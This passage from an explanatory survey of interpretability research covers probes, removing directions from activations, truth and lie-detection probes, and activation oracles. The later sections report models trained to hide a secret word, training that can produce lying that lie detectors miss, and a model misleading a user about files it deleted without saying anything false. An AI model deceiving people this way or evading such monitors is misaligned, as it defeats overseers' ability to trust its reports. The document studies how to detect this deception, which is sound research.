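A probe can also give weight to a number that says nothing about the property. Suppose the average activation is (0.5, 0) when the system prompt wins and (−0.5, 0) when the user wins, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The corrected difference is then

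Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second number has the same average in both groups, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. But it tends to rise and fall with the noise in the first number, so subtracting some of it cancels part of that noise. For example, if the system prompt is going to win and the activation happens to be (−0.3, −1), the first number alone suggests the user. The corrected score is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, which is right.

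The score h₁ − 0.8h₂ has the same gap of 1 between the group averages as h₁, but its variance is only 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages, 0.83 standard deviations from each. This gives an accuracy of about 80%, the highest any linear probe can reach on these data, compared with 69% for h₁ alone.

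The angle between the two directions can be much larger than in this example. If the second number varied only a tenth as much but was otherwise the same, the probe's weight on it would need to be ten times as large, making the weights proportional to (1, −8). Accuracy would still be 80%, but the cosine similarity with the difference of means would fall from 0.78 to 0.12. A steering step of length 1 along the probe's direction would move the first number by only 0.12 and the second by nearly ten of its standard deviations. Something like this may explain why steering along the corrected difference produced refusals and repetition.

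Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the weights of a decoder trained on brain recordings depend on the noise as well as the signal. A recording channel that contains only noise can therefore get a large weight, while one that contains signal can get almost none. This matters, for instance, to a surgeon who needs to know where a brain process originates before removing tissue. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that such noise largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

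Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter and distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how the activity changes when the property changes. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix gives the pattern. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.36, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0) again. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that, for corrected-difference probes, this multiplication completely removes the influence of the noise-only numbers.

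The difference of means in the instruction study is therefore a pattern, and the corrected difference is the matching filter. The filter predicts better because it is designed for prediction. The pattern is a more natural choice for steering, because adding it moves an activation in the direction that activations differ, on average, between the two outcomes. But the pattern is also only a correlation. If the next layer used h₁ − 0.8h₂, a step along the filter would change that value more than a step of the same length along the pattern.

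### Removing a direction and trying again

Researchers often test whether a network uses what a probe found by removing the probe's direction and checking whether the network does worse. If w has length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that an edit meant to remove information from a network doesn't remove it, so neither a large drop in performance nor the lack of one shows whether the network needs that information.

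Jiang trained small networks on tasks that require keeping track of something, such as whether the number of ones in a string so far is odd or even, or how deeply its brackets are nested. After removing a probe's direction from the activations, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Both probes scored 1.000 for a transformer on the bracket task. For a Mamba network on the odd-or-even task, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988.

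Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the same number twice, much like the one above. Removing the direction (1, 0) sets h₁ to zero but leaves h₂ intact, so a new probe still recovers the number perfectly. The network fails if the next layer reads h₁, even though the information is still there. If the next layer reads h₂ instead, the removal doesn't change the network's output, even though the network depends on the information.

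To remove the information properly, Jiang used iterative null-space projection, the method that can't separate "fly" from "food" in the frog example. Jiang removed directions until no linear probe could beat guessing or 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions were gone. Removing that many directions can damage a network whichever ones they are, so Jiang also removed the same number of random directions and compared the results.

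On the odd-or-even task and the task of reordering three objects, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 5%, which made the probes' findings look irrelevant. Removing the whole set eliminated 78–98% of the networks' advantage over guessing in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4%. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions also badly damaged performance, so Jiang relied on a comparison at 32 directions, where the difference was clear for some networks and weaker for others.

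After Jiang removed 23 directions from one Mamba network, a new probe scored 0.514, barely above guessing, but the network still solved the odd-or-even task as well as before. Jiang's method removes only what linear probes can find, so the information may have survived in a form they cannot find.

This casts doubt on some negative results. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves Sudokus and mazes by repeatedly revising its activations. Linear probes read puzzle constraints from its activations with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones. They conclude that a readable feature need not be part of the mechanism. That is true in general, but in this case the network may have used another copy of the information.

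The two worked examples suggest that removing the pattern, here the difference of means, is more efficient. When both numbers are equal, the pattern points along (1, 1), so removing it destroys both copies at once. In the noise example, a new probe can still score 59% after the filter is removed, whereas removing the pattern leaves only the second number, on which no linear probe can beat 50%. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between removing patterns and filters in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They also warn that information can remain in the way the numbers vary together, where a probe that uses squares and products could still find it.

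### Readable errors that steering can't correct

Removing the pattern can also disrupt other computations that use the same direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) found signs of this when Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions. Liu had the model answer each question ten times and looked for "overthinking", meaning wrong answers to questions it got right at least six times.

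Liu tried to distinguish overthinking from two other kinds of failure, missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. Directions based on differences of means classified 51.5% of the failures correctly and trained probes 51.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Although the two methods were about equally accurate, the mean-based directions for the three kinds of failure were more similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, than the probes' weights, for which Liu reports 0.23 to 0.54.

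Neither kind of direction helped correct the errors. Liu tried 29 ways of steering on a test set of 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. In the three settings Liu examined closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers but didn't make them better overall. Removing the mean-based direction for overthinking lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing a random direction raised it by 0.3 points on average.

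Liu suggests that the direction for overthinking overlaps heavily with one the model needs to answer at all, and acknowledges that the overthinking direction might itself be necessary for correct reasoning. Timing may also matter, because the probes were most accurate at the end of a finished answer. At the end of the question, they could separate overthinking from other failures only 54.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If the activation changes because the answer has gone wrong, a probe can use it to detect the error, but changing it back won't undo the error. Liu did find that a related probe could flag unreliable answers without changing the activations, though only modestly better than other measures that need just one answer.

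Correlations are also a poor guide to the side effects of steering. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild an activation from a small number of features. Most features correlated with only one of the four properties, yet steering a feature for one property often changed several.

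### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers might still hope to settle what an activation represents by searching harder for the right place to intervene. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this idea. Researchers write down an algorithm and look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap part of an activation between two inputs. If the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would after the corresponding swap, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

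Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some such map makes the two match. One assumption is that different inputs give different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for many language models. Another is that for every answer, there is some activation that makes the network produce it.

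Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself and output the results as variables. When an experimenter swaps a variable, the reverse map can output an activation for which the network happens to give the answer the algorithm requires. The network's answers then follow the algorithm only because the map has calculated which activation to give it.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in an experiment where the task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They trained nonlinear maps on language models whose weights were still random, and the models' answers after swaps agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time. They also found good maps for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

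The same problem arose when powerful probes learned grammar from their labels, but it is worse here because it affects the use test. If the researcher's map is powerful enough, even a successful intervention doesn't show how the network itself treats a state. This objection applies much less to the later Othello edits, because they only added a direction to the activation.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but it may exclude information that a network stores and uses nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They found that simpler maps became sufficient as a model learned the task. That suggests comparing trained and random networks by the complexity of the map each needs, much as one can compare real and random labels by description length, though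 the result would depend on how one measured complexity.

### Do networks read in straight lines?

One reply is that a network's components restrict how it can read an activation. In a transformer, the unembedding matrix computes weighted sums of the last activation, and attention heads use weighted sums to copy information from one position to another. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear probes succeed for this reason. If a component reads a feature as the weighted sum w·h, every context with the same value of the feature must give the same sum. The activations in those contexts can therefore differ only at right angles to w, so the feature has the same direction in every context.

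Researchers tested the argument by replacing the linear output of a small transformer with a nonlinear one and training it to do division modulo 97. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the network arranged numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output thus allows linearly readable activations but doesn't require them. The experiment supports the idea that how a network encodes information depends on the component that reads its activations, although most language models have linear outputs.

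The argument gives researchers a good reason to start with linear probes and answers the view that linearity is merely convenient. It doesn't show that a given probe has found something the network uses. Saurez and colleagues assume that the feature is linearly decodable through one of the network's components. This assumption is very easy to meet for the unembedding matrix. Under the condition that determined activations up to a linear change at the output, any weighted sum of activations equals some combination of token scores. Every linear probe therefore counts as decoding through the unembedding matrix, even if no token's probability depends noticeably on what the probe finds.

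Some components also don't read activations linearly. Saurez and colleagues exclude nonlinear gating. They also exclude the part of attention that determines how much weight each earlier position gets, because it multiplies activations from two positions together. The feed-forward part of each layer starts with weighted sums but then combines them nonlinearly, so it could compute the colour of an Othello disc even though no linear probe can.

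If a component reads activations linearly, its weights show which direction it uses. In the example with two equal numbers, all three probes fit the data, but the next layer's weights would be (1, 0). Researchers could look for the attention heads that determine whether Llama writes JSON or plain English, then check which of the probes' directions those heads respond to. Nanda and colleagues did something similar for Othello, matching a probe's "empty" direction to what the first layer's heads add. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not trace such components in Llama, so their steering results show that one direction can change the outcome, but not whether the model normally uses that direction to resolve conflicting instructions.

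## Truth and lies in language models

Truth has the most obvious practical use of all the properties that researchers look for in a language model's activations. If a probe could detect whether a model represents a sentence as true, it could reveal when the model outputs something it represents as false. But truth is hard to probe for, because in most collections of sentences the true ones are also the familiar, likely and commonly accepted ones.

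An economist can encourage a person to report their confidence x in a claim honestly by paying them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − x² if it turns out to be false. Someone who is 70% sure expects to earn the most by answering 0.7. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Asking it what it believes only produces more text. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They leave open whether any model has such a state.

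### Learning truth with and without labels

The most direct method is the one used to probe for tense or parts of speech. Researchers feed a model statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and record the activation at the end of each, when the model has received the whole sentence. They then train a probe to predict the label "true" or "false" from the activation.

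In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained small neural networks on five topics and tested them on the sixth, so a probe couldn't succeed just by learning which animals live in fresh water. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. Its probes classified between 69% and 88% of statements correctly on the original six topics.

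A few months before Azaria and Mitchell, Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no truth labels. It turns each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ for the answer "yes" and x⁻ for "no", and trains a probe p to minimise

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement, which would also make the first term zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to one statement and 0.2 to the other, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

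The method works even on questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But consistency is a weak constraint. A probe that got every answer backwards could also reach a loss of zero. So could a probe for what most Westerners believe, because on most questions they believe only one of the two statements. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that too many properties besides truth are consistent in this way.

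### The word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements included very few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated versions, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. At layer 56 of 60, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 82% to 37%. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, plus 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 57%.

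A score of 37% is more informative than a score of 50% would have been. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 18%. These probes apparently responded to the word, but not enough to classify negations reliably. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in simple affirmative sentences.

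Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported better results later in 2023. They used simpler, more carefully chosen statements and found that linear probes transferred between topics and between kinds of sentence, especially when the training data contained both affirmative and negated statements. They also shifted activations along a probe's direction, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Probes based on differences of means and on logistic regression transferred about equally well, but shifting activations along the difference-of-means directions had more effect, which fits the distinction between patterns and filters.

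Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation in 2024. On their account, a statement's activation is roughly

h = m + y·g + y·s·q

where m is an average activation, y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g is the general truth direction. The direction q also separates true from false, but it reverses when the sentence contains "not".

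Among affirmative statements, the true ones differ from the false ones by 2(g + q), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along g + q. A true negated statement lies at g − q from the average, and the probe gives it the score

(g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If q is longer than g, the score for a true negation is negative, and the probe classifies it as false. For example, if g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2), the score is 1 − 4 = −3. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, q cancels out and the probe points along g.

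Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them backwards scores 0. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. From layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on negated sentences, as expected from the formula. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions accounted for about a third each. In later layers g dominated, and the probes also worked well on negated sentences.

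A general truth direction seems to develop as the model processes the sentence, so the failure on negations doesn't show that the model lacks one. But this can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers. Their probes were nonlinear and their statements more varied, and either could have contributed.

### Sums, stories and flattery

Checking a statement about a capital city takes one step, but checking other statements takes several. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on claims like this reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones. But a probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city separately instead of counting, scored only 0.57 on the lists of five. Probes for equations did well on those with one operation,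 such as "37 + 15 = 52", but much worse on those with two or three.

It is unclear what the arithmetic results show about truth. A small model may be unable to work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading the equation, in which case its activations wouldn't represent whether the equation is true, and a probe couldn't detect it. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve such problems, and they note that harder statements were also longer.

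They also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the probes' directions a great deal. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. The question also improved transfer. For example, a probe trained on two-step equations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts. This may be because the model now has to prepare a "yes" or "no", and the probe may partly be reading that answer.

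Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, ethical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. This is an impressive show of stability, but it makes it less clear what the probes detect. The Frodo sentence is true only in fiction, so a probe that groups it with facts about the boiling point of water may be responding to agreement with authoritative texts rather than to truth about the world.

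Probes trained on the five types did little better than guessing on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One dataset tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after the user had claimed a relevant qualification, such as a PhD, and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. But people may reasonably change their minds after hearing an expert's opinion, so some of these answers may have been sincere, and a probe for belief should not flag those.

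In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement therefore went against what the user expected, and Ying and colleagues labelled it a lie. A score of 0.55 on these labels fits neither a probe that followed literal truth, which should have scored near 0, nor one that followed honesty in their sense, which should have scored near 1.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that probes trained on one domain don't find it. But a probe could do well on every dataset even if the model had no single general notion of truth. Suppose one number in the activation separates true from false only in statements of fact, a second does so only in replies to flattery, and each is zero in the other domain. A probe with weights (1,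 1) then works in both domains, even if nothing in the network adds the two numbers.

The steering results fit this possibility. Ying and colleagues used 1,024 factual questions to measure how steering changed a smaller Llama model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio between the two probabilities by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, even though it was the best at separating true from false across domains. Both effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 improves the odds of the right answer by only about 5%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may simply combine narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence what the model writes.

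They also looked for a better way than angles to compare probes, since accurate probes can point in very different directions. Their measure is

(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. It predicted how well a probe would transfer to another domain almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe that gives nearly the same scores as one already accurate in a domain will naturally be accurate there too.

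### Separating truth from its companions

An assistant's answers are usually true, likely, in line with its instructions and consistent with the character it is playing. Of the 16 possible combinations of these four properties, ordinary training data contain mostly two, answers with all four and answers with none. A probe trained on these data could have learned to detect any of the four properties, or a mixture of them, which is a version of the disjunction problem.

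von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built datasets with some of the missing combinations. In the largest, three models answered about 1,500 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. After checking by hand that the assistant's answers were true and the characters' false, the researchers had 8,916 responses. They then tested eight earlier linear probes.

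Most of the probes seemed to work. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three smaller datasets each set truth against one rival:

- To separate truth from likelihood, they showed the model example questions with wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. A false answer to the next question then became more likely than a true one.
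- To separate truth from a character's belief, they told the model to play someone who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but who may or may not say so.
- To separate truth from compliance, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the answers "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, for five of the earlier probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

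| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
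| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most striking results are in the compliance column, where all five earlier probes usually ranked "[11]" above "(13)". Each had therefore learned something closer to "this answer follows instructions" than to "this answer is true". The likelihood test is harder to interpret, because its scoring rule can also reward false answers.

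The new probe is trained on the same kinds of statements as the first probe in the table, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. The true answers to those questions are unlikely and go against the prompt, so the probe can't fit the data by tracking likelihood or obedience instead of truth. Its perfect scores on the three smaller tests are unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to separate these properties. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence because the training data included no such characters.

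Even so, the list of rivals is probably incomplete. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three smaller tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the characters' answers when both answers followed the same prompt, so something else must have caused the low score.

The 2026 studies also differ in what a probe is meant to detect. If a model pretending to be dishonest says something true, Ying and colleagues count the statement as a lie, but it is honest under von Klinski and colleagues' definition. A probe that was perfect by one definition would misclassify such cases by the other, so researchers have to choose between the definitions before they can call either probe a success.

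A probe may detect whether well-informed people accept a statement, rather than whether it is true. This possibility is harder to rule out because researchers can label a statement true only if they accept it themselves. They can use common misconceptions to distinguish truth from popular opinion, but only where experts already know better. To distinguish truth from expert opinion, they would need examples of experts being wrong, and they can usually identify these only after the experts have changed their minds.

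### From a correlate of truth to a belief

Even a state that tracked truth perfectly wouldn't necessarily be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for belief, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true on matters where the model ought to know the answer. They require this because beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and wrong, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

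*Coherence* extends the idea behind Burns's method. The state should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and give sensible values to combinations of sentences. If the model is 90% confident that Paris is in France, it should be no more than 90% confident that Paris is in France and Proust was French.

*Uniformity* requires the same decoding rule for every topic. If a direction means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, that counts as two rules. *Use* requires that the state help determine what the model writes, as a belief would.

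The early probes' failure on negation counts against their coherence. The evidence on uniformity is mixed, since probes transfer between many kinds of statement but not to flattery or long lists. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are encouraging evidence of use, but the general direction found by Ying and colleagues is not. Their results suggest that uniformity and use can conflict, because narrower directions had more of the right effect on answers than the general one. Uniformity seems the least essential of the four criteria, because Herrmann and Levinstein justify it largely by its value to people trying to interpret a model, and a model could have beliefs about cities and about numbers without storing them in the same way.

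Role-play also makes it unclear whose belief the probe should find. A model can argue as a flat-earther under one prompt and as a geologist under another. Von Klinski and colleagues define the model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the assistant agreed with the facts.

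This is a workable definition, but their data can't distinguish default belief from truth, because the two agree on every question. The distinction matters for lies because an assistant that sincerely repeats a misconception gives a false but honest answer, which a truth probe should flag and a belief probe shouldn't. Researchers could test which one a probe tracks by using questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. The definition also has difficulty with a model trained to deceive while acting as the ordinary assistant. Researchers can't infer what such a model believes from what it consistently says unless they already know that it has no reason to lie.

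### Is a reliable correlate enough?

Yetman thinks Levinstein and Herrmann's worry is legitimate but no different in principle from familiar doubts about heuristics. BERT, for instance, learned to judge that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" follows from "the dog was chased by the cat". The rule works on common tests of inference and fails on tests designed to expose it. Whether it is a good explanation of BERT's success depends on which tests one wants to explain. Likewise, a truth probe may detect something merely correlated with truth, and the probe's usefulness depends on where it will be used.

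Yetman adds that such a probe is still informative, because not every correlation is spurious. A state that correlates with something that tends to accompany truth also reduces uncertainty about truth. In the primary visual cortex, for example, the firing of cells directly indicates patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes it as information about objects.

This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a probe because it responds to truth indirectly, but the negation results show that the answer has limits. A probe that ranks negated statements backwards gives information about truth only to someone who knows whether the sentence contains "not" and reverses the score when it does. The comparison with vision also assumes that the model uses the state to deal with truth, as later areas of the brain use the firing to deal with objects.

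Someone who only wants to detect lies, though, may be able to accept a direction that the model never uses, provided that it reliably goes with lying. Similarly, a smoke alarm doesn't need to respond to fire itself as long as smoke and fire go together in the building where it hangs. Most importantly, the link between the direction and lying must hold across situations, and the tests so far give reasons to doubt that it does. Lies are likely to come in unusual situations, such as when a model is playing a part, following a bad instruction or trying to please someone, and many probes failed in such situations.

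A probe used to detect lies also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.976 and its scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the threshold is set so that 1% of honest answers trigger an alarm, the probe catches about 68% of lies. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, only about one alarm in sixteen will be real. The probe could still help choose which answers a person should check, but a single alarm would not justify accusing a model of lying.

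A probe that detects only a correlate of lying is riskier if developers use it to train the model. Training would then reward whatever lowers the probe's score, whether that is honesty or lying that the probe doesn't detect. A probe that worked well before training could therefore stop working. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported in 2025 that training with lie detectors can lead to either honesty or undetected lying.

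Even a perfect probe for belief would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Suppose a model deleted a user's files yesterday and, when the user asks about them, replies that it hasn't deleted anything today. The model believes what it says, so a lie detector should not flag the reply. To catch this, a probe would have to detect what the model expects the user to conclude.

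## Describing activations in sentences

Researchers would need another probe, with its own labelled examples, to detect a model that deceives people without saying anything false. An activation verbaliser, which is a language model that reads activations and describes them in ordinary sentences, would be more flexible. It can combine words freely, whereas reading an activation through the output layer of the model being studied only ranks single tokens.

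### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds the activation under study, v, to the oracle's own early activation, h:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

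The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the oracle gets v at a twentieth of its original length, so that neither vector dominates the other.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the original model's instructions ("What is the assistant's tone?"), and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it was given. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the text that produced the activations.

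In the most impressive tests, the oracle has to report facts that aren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only the words "My name is" and one of the names. They asked the oracle for details about that person, such as their favourite food or sport. The oracle was a copy of the model from before this training, so it hadn't been trained on the answers. For the open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. These scores are low, but linear probes had reached only 25% on a similar dataset.

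Other models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations.

An oracle can also answer open-ended questions. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted a model's original activations from its activations after further training, gave the oracle the difference, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. From the oracle's replies, a second model could work out the topic of the training, for example risky financial advice. A probe could have identified that topic only if someone had already suspected it.

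The oracles' answers are often wrong, and they rarely express uncertainty because nobody trained them to. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to prove wrong, and that they confidently make up details when asked for them.

### Does the answer come from the activation?

Suppose a model processes the text "United States" and an oracle correctly outputs that the country's currency is the dollar. The model may have retrieved "dollar" and the oracle found it in the activation, or the oracle may have found only "United States" and supplied "dollar" from its own training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this second kind of shortcut text inversion, because the oracle reconstructs the text and answers from that.

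*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this shortcut could explain. The paper calls information about a model privileged if someone can get it from the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and questions that earlier studies had used to show that verbalisers work, but no activations. Like the control tasks for grammar probes, this baseline measures what the reader can do without the thing it is supposed to read.

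On Llama 3, the trained verbaliser and the text-only baseline both averaged 64%. On Ministral, another open model, the verbaliser scored 61% and the baseline 68%. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This worked about as well as the verbaliser for most types of question. That is to be expected, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model's activations almost surely determine its prompt.

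These results show only that the questions couldn't detect whether the verbalisers used the shortcut. Li and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the verbaliser and the model under study had learned different facts. On this task, the verbalisers often answered from what they themselves had learned.

The invented biographies come from the same project. In the original version, verbalisers did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin, so the best reply to the objection is the later results of 14% and 35%, which show that verbalisers convey some privileged information. But most of an auditor's questions won't concern invented people, and a correct answer to those could still come from either source.

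### Learning not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle does worse if it trains on activations from the model an auditor suspects. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game with one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on each copy's activations.

The effect was clearest for models that were trained only on the game and still gave hints. An oracle trained on the original Qwen identified the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret.

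Linear probes could still read the secret word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle, but the later layers suppressed it before the answer. This is possibly because nearly all the activations the oracle trained on contained a trace of the word. A signal that is always present doesn't help distinguish one right answer from another, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

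### Into English and back

Activation oracles need training examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code, which in this case is English.

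The system has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After that, they needed no more summaries. In the version they released for open models, each training step goes as follows:

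1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a list of numbers, and the program measures the squared distance |h − ĥ|².
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the smallest distances, while a penalty keeps it close to the style of the summaries.
4. The reconstructor's weights change so that its outputs move closer to the real activations.

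The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

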